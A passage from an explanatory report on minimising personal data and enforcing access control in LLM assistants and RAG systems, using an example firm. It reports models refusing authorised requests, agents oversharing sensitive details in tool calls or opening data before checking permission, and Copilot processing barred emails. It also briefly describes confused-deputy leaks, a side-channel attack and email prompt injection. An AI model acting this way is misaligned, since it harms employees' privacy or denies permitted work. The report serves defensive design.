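| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Exaone Deep (32B) | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
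| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Figures such as 7B give how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model has, in billions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more minimisation. The gap between 85.7% and 19.3% supports this, but much of it comes from one very small model. Among the other eight, the share of removable phrases ranged from about 60% to 86% and did not follow size closely, since the 7B model tolerated more removal than the 32B one.

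The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much can be removed from a prompt. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly five times in a row, so the questions were easy for them, and a name or a town seldom decides a medical exam question. The conversations are closer to what a sales manager types. Even there, GPT-5 needed only about one sensitive phrase in seventeen exactly as the user wrote it. Removing phrases also hid more than generalising them. Attackers given only the rewritten text guessed 2.7–7.7% of removed phrases and 5.6–14.9% of generalised ones, depending on the dataset.

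The researchers then asked the models to choose the treatments in one pass, without any search. This is the version a firm could use on live prompts, but it worked badly. Compared with the search results for GPT-5, most choices disclosed more than necessary. The models tended to generalise phrases they could have removed, even when told that removal protects more. Mistral, Qwen and GPT-4.1 generalised nearly all web addresses, email addresses and ID numbers in the conversations and removed at most 2%, while the Claude models often kept places, dates and employers. Some choices hid more than the search had and still produced a useful answer, so the search does not always find the minimum disclosure.

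A firm can use the slow method to set rules for the fast one. It can run the search offline on invented employees for each common kind of request, then use the results to write a rule. For example, the rule for planning cover could be to remove names and diagnoses, generalise physical limits and keep dates. Software can then apply the rule to real prompts without using a model to decide which details are needed.

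### Whether newer work agrees

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones. If more capable models continue to need less data, today's should need even less, but the closest newer studies address somewhat different questions.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, built Veilmind-4B, a small model that runs on the user's own machine. It finds the sensitive statements in a prompt, decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one with an invented alternative, and restores the originals in the answer. They trained it on examples from a larger model and tested it on 200 prompts. In privacy-first mode, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the outside model, compared with 52.6% before training. In answer-first mode, it kept 62.8% of them in the prompt.

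These percentages agree in direction with the search results, since a model that selects in advance what to send another model still passes on far more than the search found necessary. The figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues counted whole statements and Zhou and colleagues counted phrases.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found a partly similar effect of model size. It measured how many characters software could delete from prompts made up of worked examples before the output changed. The average was 85.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 51.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only 44.1% for a 24-billion-parameter model. The study did not examine personal data, so it shows only that large models often need less text.

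### Retrieved passages

In the example firm, most of the context comes from documents. The manager types two sentences, and the search may fetch five pages. Even after the software removes Daniel's diagnosis from the prompt, the search can bring it back into the context by fetching his message to HR, so rewriting the prompt alone protects him very little.

A firm can minimise the personal data in documents when it builds the index or when it answers a question. Because the firm does not know the question when it builds the index, removing every diagnosis at that stage would suit a sales manager but deprive an HR officer of information they need, unless the firm keeps separate indexes for separate purposes. Once someone asks a question, the firm knows the purpose, and software can redact the retrieved passages accordingly before the model reads them.

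Redacting personal data is fast enough to do on every request. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) timed several redaction methods in software that turns CVs into staff profiles. The fastest method that caught every personal detail took a median of 13.48 milliseconds, 0.15% of the 9,120 milliseconds that the model call took.

Accurate redaction is the harder problem. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on redacting 200 whole documents, including emails, financial records and government forms. Annotators marked details as mandatory if they should never be shared, and as contextual if sharing them may be fine depending on who reads them. The score divides the number of mandatory details a model covered by the total number of mandatory details plus penalties for careless redaction. A model that covers eight of ten mandatory details and blanks out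 one harmless sentence scores 8 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 0.73.

The best large models averaged 0.71. Among small models that a firm could easily run on its own machines, the best reached 0.58. The models that redact best are therefore often ones that a firm would have to send its unredacted documents to.

On a subset of 48 documents, the 85 people in the accompanying study scored 0.77, while the best models scored 0.81. The people redacted 89.4% of mandatory details but only 47.7% of contextual ones, with some redacting almost all the contextual details and others almost none. Daniel's absence is a contextual detail, so HR has to decide whether the sales team should see it. The benchmark also tested each document alone, without a user's question, so it doesn't measure how well a model would redact for a particular purpose.

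For records with fixed fields, the firm can avoid redaction. Instead of letting the assistant search HR files for sick leave, the firm can give it a tool that takes an employee's name and returns two dates. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to the content of a record, because the tool returns only the fields on its allowlist. It doesn't help with email, which isn't divided into fields.

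### Tool calls

Agents send data out as well as read it. Earlier, the assistant searched an outside staffing site for "temporary account manager, employee recovering from surgery", although the site needed only the first three words. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off, and marked which details each tool needed. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. All three models told the manager about the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs."

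Explicit instructions to protect privacy, with examples, reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. These models are old, and the sample is only 20 tasks per model, which Li and Xu chose because they contain personal details, so the rates are not estimates for office work in general. They do show that a prompt instruction is a weak control, since even the most responsive model failed to follow it in more than a third of calls.

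ToolMinimize is software that sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites each call before it leaves. It works in four stages.

The check first classifies the sensitive details in a tool call, using patterns to find phone numbers and similar data, and lists to find revealing names, such as that of a cancer hospital. Each detail the tool does not need then contributes to the call's score its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, multiplied by its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside service with no data protection contract.

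In the third stage, the software uses the tool's schema, the formal description of the fields it accepts, to work out which data the tool needs. It treats optional fields as unnecessary unless the schema marks them as necessary. Finally, it rewrites the call by removing fields, generalising values, replacing them with invented ones, or shortening them, for example by rounding map coordinates. If something goes wrong, it blocks the call by default.

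In Li and Xu's example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends the weather service the hospital's name, street address and postcode. The hospital's name scores 4 because it implies cancer, and the address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. The software rewrites the location as "New York, NY", which reduces the score to 0 without affecting the forecast. By the same method, the staffing search would score 4 for the surgery, or 3.2 if the firm has a contract with the site, and 0 once the software removes the phrase.

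On 60 scripted scenarios, ToolMinimize cut the average score from 11.68 to 0.59. Ordinary detection of personal data reduced it to 4.29, and the best privacy instruction to 6.71. A system that blocked suspicious calls reached 0.47 but let only 3% of the tasks through. The scripted agents overshared far more than real ones, so the live test is more informative. In that test, ToolMinimize cut the score by 81.2% to 92.0% on 307 calls by three real models. In scripted tests on 25 published tool schemas with no special privacy markings, it cut the score by 79.0%.

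Those percentages overstate how much the software protects people because they cover only the details it noticed. Its patterns caught 43.5% of direct identifiers such as names and ID numbers, and adding a language-processing library raised that to 73.9%. Any identifiers it misses go out unchanged.

The claim that every rewritten call remained valid means only that each call still fitted the tool's format and kept the fields marked as necessary. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to the end against mock tools, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four failed because the software had removed an address that a map route depended on. On 50 outside scenarios, the software cut the score by 89.1%, but only 60% of tasks kept everything they needed.

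The basic version also leaves private details in emails, such as mentions of anxiety and panic attacks, because it treats the whole message body as a necessary field. Li and Xu added an optional check in which GPT-4o judges whether the task needs each detail. The check removed the unnecessary details from all 14 test emails and added about 0.8 seconds per call. If a firm rented the checking model from a different provider, the check would send the private text to one more company.

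ToolMinimize covers only the data sent in a tool call. The data a tool returns, such as the clients' private phone numbers that arrive with the account names, also needs to be minimised before it enters the context.

### Identity in what remains

A text can still identify someone after their name is removed. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with text cleaned by anonymisation tools. The researchers built fictional people from US census statistics and had a model write texts about them, such as a transcript of a medical appointment. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation or date of birth. The researchers ran the texts through twelve anonymisation tools, then had an LLM try to recover the identifiers. They counted a person as re-identified if the LLM recovered the direct identifier,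 or if the indirect ones it recovered narrowed the US population to fewer than five people.

On average, the LLM re-identified 44% of people when the original text stated the details plainly, and 69% when the details were worded unusually. When the text only hinted at the details, the tools only reduced the rate from 32% to 28%. With plainly stated details, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers, because the tools usually caught the direct ones.

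Anonymising prompts is much harder within a firm of 2,000 staff. The tools in *RAT-Bench* had to hide each person among the whole US population, whereas a colleague trying to identify Daniel has only 2,000 candidates, and the provider may already hold the firm's earlier prompts. The description "an account manager with eleven accounts, off until the 14th" is enough to identify him.

An anonymiser that repeatedly rewrote plainly written texts, using an LLM's guesses as feedback, left 2% of people re-identifiable when it had the exact list of identifying details to look for. With a general list from Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, the figure was 56%. The example firm would do better to list what identifies its own people, such as account lists, team names and leave dates, than to rely on a tool's standard settings.

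### When the task needs the fact

Some requests make no sense without the sensitive details. An HR officer who asks whether Daniel's operation qualifies him for extended sick pay has to let the model read about the operation. The firm can still remove his name, because eligibility doesn't depend on it.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing sensitive details depends on the purpose of the prompt. They took 384 prompts, each with exactly five sensitive statements, deleted one statement at a time and had another model score the change in answer quality. The scale has no natural unit, so only the comparisons are meaningful. Deleting health details from prompts that asked the model to carry out a task improved the score slightly, by 0.19, but deleting them from requests for personal support lowered it by 5.78. Deleting details about the user's relationships from task prompts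 lowered it by 14.25. The same kind of fact can be unnecessary for one purpose and essential for another, so a rule such as "always remove health data" will sometimes be wrong.

Replacing a fact with an invented one is often worse than removing it. In task prompts that mentioned health, removal scored 14.04 points higher than replacement, because the model treated the invented illness as true and solved the wrong problem. Replacement did slightly better when the detail mainly kept a conversation natural, or when a made-up sum of money was enough to demonstrate a calculation. In the sick-pay question, an invented operation could lead the model to answer confidently about the wrong entitlement.

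One sensitive fact can also reveal another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the user is a student, and deleting the statement that they study protects nothing if the word "student" remains. To find such pairs, they calculate a score, which is the effect of deleting both statements minus the sum of the effects of deleting each one. They treat a positive score as a sign of overlap, but overlapping facts can also score negative. For example, Daniel's plan still works if the mention of either his knee or his driving limit is deleted, but deleting both ruins it, which gives a negative score. The advice to treat overlapping facts together is sound whichever sign the score takes.

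### Detectors that miss names and languages

Automatic minimisation depends on finding the sensitive phrase first. In the CV test, fixed patterns caught 88.9% of personal data but missed every name that the software did not already know, while Presidio caught everything. In *RAT-Bench*, Presidio left 48% of people re-identifiable in plain English texts, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. A general LLM with a redaction prompt left 24% to 26% re-identifiable in all three languages. The CV test measured whether software found the listed items, whereas *RAT-Bench* measured whether anyone could still identify the person. A multinational firm that chose Presidio based on an English test would leave its Spanish-speaking staff much less protected than its English-speaking staff.

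In 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small redaction model that a firm can run on its own machines. It scored about 97% on a standard test of detecting personal data, but only 0.58 in *RedactionBench*. It looks for eight kinds of information (people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords), but not health information. In the manager's prompt, it would probably mask Daniel's name and the return date but leave in the knee operation, even though the plan needs the date and not the operation.

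OpenAI's published example has a similar flaw, because it masks the launch date in an email written to confirm that date. The company recommends adapting the model to each organisation's data, and reports that a small amount of such training raised its score on one specialised task from 54% to 96%. It also warns that the model is not an anonymisation tool and may do worse on unfamiliar languages and naming conventions.

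*RedacBench* (2026), a test built on public emails and student essays, found that even leading models struggled to redact text completely while keeping it useful. It cautions against automatic redaction in healthcare, law and finance without close human oversight. The example firm cannot check every prompt by hand, so it has to keep the most sensitive records away from the assistant and use detection for the rest.

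### The cost in answer quality

The studies differ on how much redaction harms answers. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one 75% to 80% of the time. *Redakto* (2026), which tested another redaction tool, found no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases.

Part of the difference may come from the models. *LLM-Redactor* used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that the smallest model handled missing details worst. *LLM-Redactor* also used small samples, with 50 prompts in two of the comparisons and 20 in the third.

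The question given to the judge matters at least as much. *LLM-Redactor* had its judge choose the better of two answers, and an answer that mentions the user's actual circumstances will often win even if both would do. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the new answer still did the job. Their question is closer to Article 5, which limits data to what the purpose needs, even if more data would make the reply slightly more polished. For cover plans, the firm can ask its sales managers to read a batch of plans made from minimised prompts and mark each one usable or not, without showing them the versions made from full prompts.

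## Access control when a model retrieves documents for users

Even if the example firm minimises data carefully, its assistant still needs access to some sensitive records because HR officers use it too. Access control, which checks whether a particular user may read or change a particular piece of data, keeps those records from the sales team. Most firms already run such checks on their file shares and databases, but an LLM assistant can bypass them because it uses its own account to read a copy of the data on the user's behalf.

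### Roles and attributes

In the usual form of role-based access control, described in *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025), permissions belong to roles and users receive them by holding a role. A user may read a document if at least one of their roles allows it. When an HR officer moves to sales, an administrator changes one entry and the officer loses access to every HR file.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies access based on properties of the user, the data and the circumstances. For example, an HR officer may open a sick-leave record if the employee works in a department the officer is responsible for and the request comes from the firm's own network. With roles alone, the first condition would require a separate HR role for every department. The extra precision makes the rules harder to audit. To find out who can read an employee's doctor's letter, an auditor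 can check a list of roles in a role-based system, but has to evaluate an attribute rule separately for each person, which means 2,000 checks in a firm of 2,000 people.

Both methods are deterministic, so the same user, document and circumstances always produce the same decision. File systems often store the permissions as an access control list (ACL) attached to each file, showing which people or groups may open it.

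### How a search index loses the permissions

The firm's indexing software has to read everything that any user might ask about, so the IT department gives it a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, that can read HR, sales and email records. When the software copies an employee's HR file into the index, the file's access control list (ACL) stays in the HR system unless somebody writes code to copy it too.

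When the sales manager asks about Daniel, the assistant searches the index through the same service account. The database confirms that this account may read the passages, and the manager receives text they are not allowed to read, even though every check that ran gave the correct result. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own wide permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

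Search ranks passages by relevance, so it does not by itself stop users from retrieving documents they aren't allowed to see. For example, a doctor's letter about an employee's absence matches a question about that absence equally well whoever asks it.

To fix this, the firm has to copy the ACL onto every passage and send the user's identity with every search. The assistant should have no permissions beyond those of the person asking. If each passage lists by name everyone who may read it, moving one HR officer to sales means updating the list on every HR passage, and the officer keeps access until the software finishes. Labelling those passages "HR group" instead lets the firm make the change in one membership record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls permissions stored with passages brittle because a policy change can affect every passage.

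### Old permissions that were too loose

An index that copies document permissions also copies any mistakes in them. Suppose someone in HR saves a salary spreadsheet in a project folder that the whole firm can open, and the file inherits the folder's permissions. For seven years, nobody outside the project opens it because nobody else knows it is there. Then a colleague asks the assistant what account managers earn, and the assistant retrieves the spreadsheet because it is the best match.

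Every control in the previous section would let the model retrieve this file, because its ACL includes everyone. The file's obscurity had protected it until the firm installed a good search tool. NHIMG, which runs courses on securing machine accounts, advises organisations to look for such files because conversational search can expose them.

The firm has to correct permissions at the source, preferably before it builds the index. It can scan for files that mention pay or health and are open to more than, say, fifty people, then leave them out of the index until their owners confirm who should have access. Indexing only reviewed folders is safer still and follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

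### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply permissions at two points in retrieval. Early filtering puts the permission rule inside the database query, so the search considers only passages the user may read. Late filtering searches everything, takes the best matches and then removes those the user may not read. The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes both methods. Unlike an output filter, both check permissions before the model reads any passages.

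Suppose that the firm keeps everything in one index and the assistant fetches five passages per question. The sales manager asks for a plan to cover Daniel's absence, and these are the closest matches:

| Rank | Passage | May the sales manager read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel's message to HR about his operation | No |
| 2 | Doctor's letter | No |
| 3 | Calendar entry: Daniel away until the 14th | Yes |
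| 4 | HR note on Daniel's sick pay | No |
| 5 | List of Daniel's eleven accounts | Yes |
| 6 | Colleagues' free hours | Yes |
| 7 | Client visits booked for the month | Yes |
| 8 | Handover notes from Daniel's last holiday | Yes |

With late filtering, the database returns passages 1 to 5 and the filter removes three. The model receives the return date and the account list but nothing about who is free, so it cannot write a useful plan. If the filter has a bug, the model receives all five passages, including the doctor's letter. With early filtering, the database returns passages 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The plan is better, and no forbidden text leaves the database.

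Late filtering can recover the missing passages if the software fetches more at the start, and eight would be enough here. In general, if a share f of the matches is forbidden, the software has to fetch about k ÷ (1 − f) passages to end up with k usable ones. For five usable passages, it has to fetch about 13 when 60% of the matches are forbidden and 500 when 99% are. A 99% share is plausible for a junior employee searching the whole firm's email.

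Figures for how often late filtering exposes data vary widely because they count different things. The highest comes from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 RAG defences, reports that in Namboothiri's study, fetching documents before checking permissions exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. The survey does not specify whether the exposed passages reached the model. A working late filter would have removed them before that point, so the figure probably counts searches in which forbidden passages left the database and only the filter could keep them from the model.

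*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) simulated 10,000 histories of an agent's memory shared by several people. Unfiltered search put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts. A late filter, which took 20 candidates and checked them before the model read any, let no forbidden items through. With either late or early filtering, an average of 97.2% of the relevant permitted items appeared in the top five results. Without a filter, the average was 67.4%, because forbidden items crowded out permitted ones. The test favoured late filtering in one respect, since there were at most eight competing items and the 20 candidates never ran out.

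A permission filter that fails can expose documents to users who should not see them. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants, meaning separate customers or teams that share one system. In the split design, application code combined search results with permissions from a separate table. In the unified design, one PostgreSQL database held all the data and applied the permission conditions within the query. In a test of 1,000 queries, the split design leaked data between tenants in two (0.2%) and the unified design in none.

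Those two leaks came from simulated bugs in the filter code, so the 0.2% reflects how often the simulation made the filter fail and is little guide to how often a real one would. Budigi and Sirigiri also imitated the split design's specialised search database with ordinary PostgreSQL tables. The useful result is that late filtering leaks whenever one piece of application code goes wrong. If Namboothiri's figure means what it seems to, most queries retrieve documents that this code must remove.

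Namboothiri argues in a related paper that systems should settle authorisation before they define which passages a search may consider, and adds that many defences aim for this order without stating it.

### What row-level security does and does not guarantee

The survey describes Budigi and Sirigiri's result as a success for row-level security, a database feature that attaches a rule to a table. The administrator writes the rule once, for example that a row is visible only if the current user's groups appear in the row's list of readers. The assistant passes the user's identity to the database with each request. The database applies the rule to every query on that table, even if the programmer who wrote the query forgot about permissions.

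The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print states the tenant and the list of permitted users as conditions, which a programmer could leave out of the next query. Their claim that nobody can forget the filter holds only if the rule is attached to the table. Even then, PostgreSQL by default does not apply such rules to the table's owner. If a firm turns on row-level security but lets the assistant connect as the owner, the rules do not restrict what the assistant retrieves. This is an easy mistake to make with a service account.

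Hidden rows can also affect what a user observes, such as how long a query takes. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes an attack that used such side effects to recover protected text from PostgreSQL and two widely used search engines. The attacker must be able to send many carefully chosen queries, so the attack matters more for a service with outside customers than for the sales manager.

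All of these methods depend on correct labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested early filtering with 12.5% of the permission labels missing, in a system that treated unlabelled documents as open. The system reproduced between 9.4% and 12.5% of the tested items word for word, although it had blocked them when the labels were clean. Denying access to unlabelled passages closes this gap, but some questions go unanswered until somebody supplies the labels.

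*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the methods by filtering most documents early, adding a late filter in case the early one fails, and keeping the most restricted class in a physically separate index. In the example firm, the separate index would hold HR files, and the sales version of the assistant would have no connection to it. The firm would have to keep duplicate copies of documents that both teams need, and some questions could not be answered from a single index.

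### Everyone in the conversation

When an assistant answers in a group chat, several people can read the answer, not only the person who asked. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a finance chief's agent that posts executive pay in a shared channel where junior analysts can read it. The agent checked the finance chief's permissions correctly but did not check the analysts'.

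In *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that an assistant should use a document only if its access control list covers everyone involved in the interaction, including people who only receive the output. When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email, for example, the assistant may use only documents that both of them can open. This also limits what Bob could extract by hiding instructions in the email.

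In a group chat, an assistant should use only documents that every member may read. If a sales manager and an HR officer are discussing an employee's return from sick leave, and only the officer may read the employee's sick-pay note, the assistant cannot use the note in that chat. The officer can still ask about it privately. The rule becomes restrictive in large channels, where one member without access to a document prevents the assistant from using it for everyone. It also has to cover people who join later, because they can usually read earlier messages. A firm could check the channel's membership at each answer and hide earlier answers from newcomers who lack permission to read the documents used in them.

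Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue that only deterministic checks can guarantee that a model will not reveal content from documents a user is not allowed to open. They consider input cleaning, output filters and data loss prevention (DLP) insufficient because each catches leaks only with some probability. DLP software detects sensitive data and blocks or reports its movement. It can recognise a salary figure, but it cannot tell whether the answer drew that figure from a file the reader is not allowed to open.

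### Models trained on the firm's documents

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on an organisation's own documents, so that it learns their vocabulary and content. A RAG system retrieves separate passages, so it can check permissions and drop those the user may not see. Fine-tuning removes the point at which this check could run, because the model's parameters mix what it learned from all the documents. If the example firm fine-tunes one model on HR and sales files and gives it to everyone, the model may reveal pay policies to a salesperson without searching any files, possibly in paraphrase.

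Bhatt and colleagues want a fine-tuned model to inherit the permissions of its training data, so that only users allowed to read every training document can use it. They consider removing names from the training files and training with added noise inadequate for business secrets, though both reduce what a model memorises. Differential privacy, the best-known method of training with noise, limits what a model reveals about any single record. But a pay policy may appear in hundreds of related documents, and protecting them all together requires so much noise that the model becomes useless.

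The rule creates a trade-off between the number of users and the number of documents. A model for the whole firm can learn only from files that everyone may read, while a model trained on the HR archive can serve only HR. If an administrator names the intended users, the software selects every document whose ACL includes them all. Otherwise, it has to find a group of users and a set of documents that every one of them may read, a combination called a biclique. Finding the largest biclique is computationally very hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each distinct ACL in the firm as a candidate group, collect all the documents that group can read, add anyone else who can read them all, and keep the combination with the most user-document pairs.

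For example, suppose sales staff and line managers can both read 1,000 sales guides, while HR and line managers can both read 200 pay policies. The first combination has 2,000 links (two groups times 1,000 documents) and the second has 400, so the method would build a sales model for sales staff and line managers. The firm may need a different model more, since the link count measures coverage and doesn't reflect how useful the documents are.

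Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a company's own files. The rule prevents the leak it targets as long as the ACLs are correct. If they are wrong, as with the 2019 salary spreadsheet, the model can expose a file's contents just as a search index can. The firm also has to reapply the rule when permissions change. For example, if it withdraws a sales guide from the sales team, the model still contains the guide's content, so the firm has to retrain the model or stop the team from using it.

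### Filters that learn

Some researchers want software that decides access by the meaning of the text, because access control lists are coarse and quickly become outdated. Lorenzo and colleagues built ARBITER, which uses an LLM to check the user's question, and then the answer, against a plain-language description of the user's role. A separate model checks that the answer is supported by the retrieved documents. An administrator can change a role by editing its description, without training a new classifier.

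The test of ARBITER used 389 questions and 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each spell belongs to certain character classes. The correct response was to block 261 of the questions and allow the other 128. With its best model, ARBITER was right 85% of the time. With the same model, a static filter that compared the user's role with each document's tags was right 91% of the time.

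The six-point gap understates the difference in leaks. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that ARBITER failed to block about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static filter failed to block about five. Both refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate questions. The test is very different from office work, and at least one of its labels looks wrong. It marks a sorcerer's question about Lightning Bolt as one to refuse, although the game's rules give sorcerers that spell.

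The static filter's mistakes support part of the case for learned filters. Sometimes the static filter withheld the document but the model answered from what it already knew, which a permission check on documents cannot prevent. For the example firm, this matters mainly if it has fine-tuned its model on internal files.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, act inside the model instead of checking its text. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues ran the same question with and without a statement of the user's permissions, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. In one model with 3,584 numbers per hidden state, just 13 directions captured 80% of the variation in these differences. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions, R, and adjusts the hidden state h along them:

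h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z), where z = Rh

Here z is the position of the hidden state along those directions, z̃ is the position after an adjustment learned for the user's permission level, and α sets the strength of that adjustment. Everything else in the model stays the same. On questions about medical administration, with four roles and four permission levels for each, between 0.0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information.

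PERMIT addresses a limit of ACLs, which usually treat a document as a whole. The minutes of a sales meeting may contain one sentence about Daniel's operation and forty that the whole team needs, but an ACL can only hide the minutes or show them. PERMIT lets the model read the minutes and tell some users less. However, the sentence about Daniel is then in the model's context, from which it can reach logs and tool calls. At the 2.5% rate, one answer in forty also still discloses something. The firm would also need access to the model's internal states, which providers of rented models seldom give.

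More capable models judge permissions better, but still unreliably. *SudoBench* (2026) gave agents matched pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. When the system told the models who had authorised what, they refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. They completed only 61% to 63% of authorised requests in every condition, and sometimes refused only because the data came from HR. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested the recent GPT-6.2 Astra on 12 tasks in which the agent had to establish its right to read data before opening them. Astra opened data too early in 13.9% of runs. A general checklist reduced this to zero, but the result is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

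A firm can get the benefit of both approaches by applying the learned filter after the fixed one and letting it only remove material. When the learned filter makes a mistake, it either removes useful text or leaves in text that the ACL already let through, so it never exposes a file that the ACL blocks. The error rate would be alarming if ARBITER were the only barrier between the sales team and HR files, but as a second check on meeting minutes that the whole sales team may open, it would catch some sentences that an ACL cannot.

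### A permitted reader with the wrong purpose

An HR officer is allowed to open Daniel's sick-leave record to arrange his pay. She also sits on a promotion panel and asks the assistant to compare three candidates, including Daniel, for reliability. The assistant finds Daniel's absences and ranks him last. Because she has permission to read the record, the access control list (ACL) doesn't block the retrieval, even though Daniel gave HR the information for a different reason.

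The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, information flows properly when the flow fits the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on. In Daniel's case, only the transmission principle has changed. HR received the information about his sick leave on the understanding that it was for administering his absence.

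Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, turn this theory into a fixed gate between the model and the documents. A responsible person labels each document with the roles that may receive it and a sensitivity level. When a user asks a question, the gate checks three things for each candidate document:

1. The user's role is valid in the setting they are acting in. A doctor working in an administrative capacity does not count as a doctor.
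2. The document's label lists that role.
3. For sensitive documents, the user has a recorded link to the person concerned, as a nurse has to an assigned patient.

If any check fails, the gate denies access. It never processes the document's text or the user's question, so nothing written in either can make it release more.

The gate matched its policy for all 2,520 possible pairs of 105 invented clinical documents and 24 invented people, which Thornton and colleagues present as a check that they built it correctly. Their main experiment tested whether an LLM could write the labels. Seven configurations of six models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Under the resulting policies, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents to the wrong people and refused between 26 and 100 legitimate requests. Relabelling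 the same documents with the same instructions changed between 13 and 124 access decisions.

The proposed explanation is that a document shows what it contains but not who should receive it. A doctor's letter is plainly medical, but nothing in it shows whether the firm wants the occupational health nurse to see it. One person wrote the reference labels, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, though that cannot explain why a model's own answers were inconsistent. The models were also older than those in *DEPUTYBENCH*, and a newer one might do better if given the firm's written policy, though somebody would still have to write it.

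A separate test used 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The best model matched the legal outcome in 87.8% of them, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. A model that never prohibited anything but got every other case right would have scored 90.7%.

The Privacy Conductor's gate only partly handles the case of the promotion panel. If the firm registers the panel as a separate setting, the HR officer's role does not carry over to it, and the gate withholds the sick-leave record. If she asks from her ordinary HR session, the gate releases the record, because it ignores the question and does not check the transmission principle separately from role and relationship. Ignoring the question protects the gate from clever wording but also prevents it from detecting the purpose of the request.

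The firm therefore has to establish the purpose from something other than the prompt. It can give the promotion panel a version of the assistant that can search appraisals but not absence records, and state in its HR policy that panel members must use it. This prevents careless misuse. An officer who deliberately looks up Daniel's absences in the other version can still misuse them, as she could by opening the file herself, and the firm would have to rely on its records of who searched for what.

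### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a user's emails and files. Organisations can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to an email and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. The user can still open the email, because the policy restricts only what Copilot may do with it. Early in 2026, Copilot failed to follow a policy of this kind.

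In February 2026 BleepingComputer reported on a Microsoft service alert (CW1226324) about Copilot Chat, which was summarising emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite confidential labels and data loss prevention (DLP) policies that should have excluded them. Microsoft had first detected the fault on 21 January. It blamed a code error and began to roll out a fix in early February.

Microsoft replied that the fault had not given anyone access to information they were not already authorised to see, because the users had written the emails themselves. It said its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. It then deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

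The reply is a fair defence as far as access between people is concerned. An employee who reads a summary of their own draft learns nothing new, and the fault did not show one user's mailbox to another. But the system processed emails that customers had written a rule to bar it from using, which is a leak in the sense that data reached a system not meant to have it. This could matter to a law firm that had promised a client to keep certain correspondence out of AI tools, even if the only human reader was the lawyer who wrote it.

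The case also weakens the claim that deterministic checks are enough. A label check is the kind of fixed rule that Bhatt and colleagues recommend, and a programming mistake made it fail for two folders. When a fixed rule fails, though, it fails the same way each time, so testing can find the fault more easily. The example firm could repeat its nonsense-word test after every update, using an email labelled confidential. It would need to put a copy in each folder, because a test of the inbox alone would probably have passed throughout the fault.

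## Preventing leaks when a model reads untrusted text or acts on its own

An access control check determines whether the sales manager may open a document, but it does not control what the assistant does after reading it. An outsider can influence the assistant's behaviour through prompt injection, for example by sending the manager an email. The attacker does not need an account at the firm. They only need to put the text somewhere the assistant will read it when an employee asks a question.

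### Why correct permissions do not stop it

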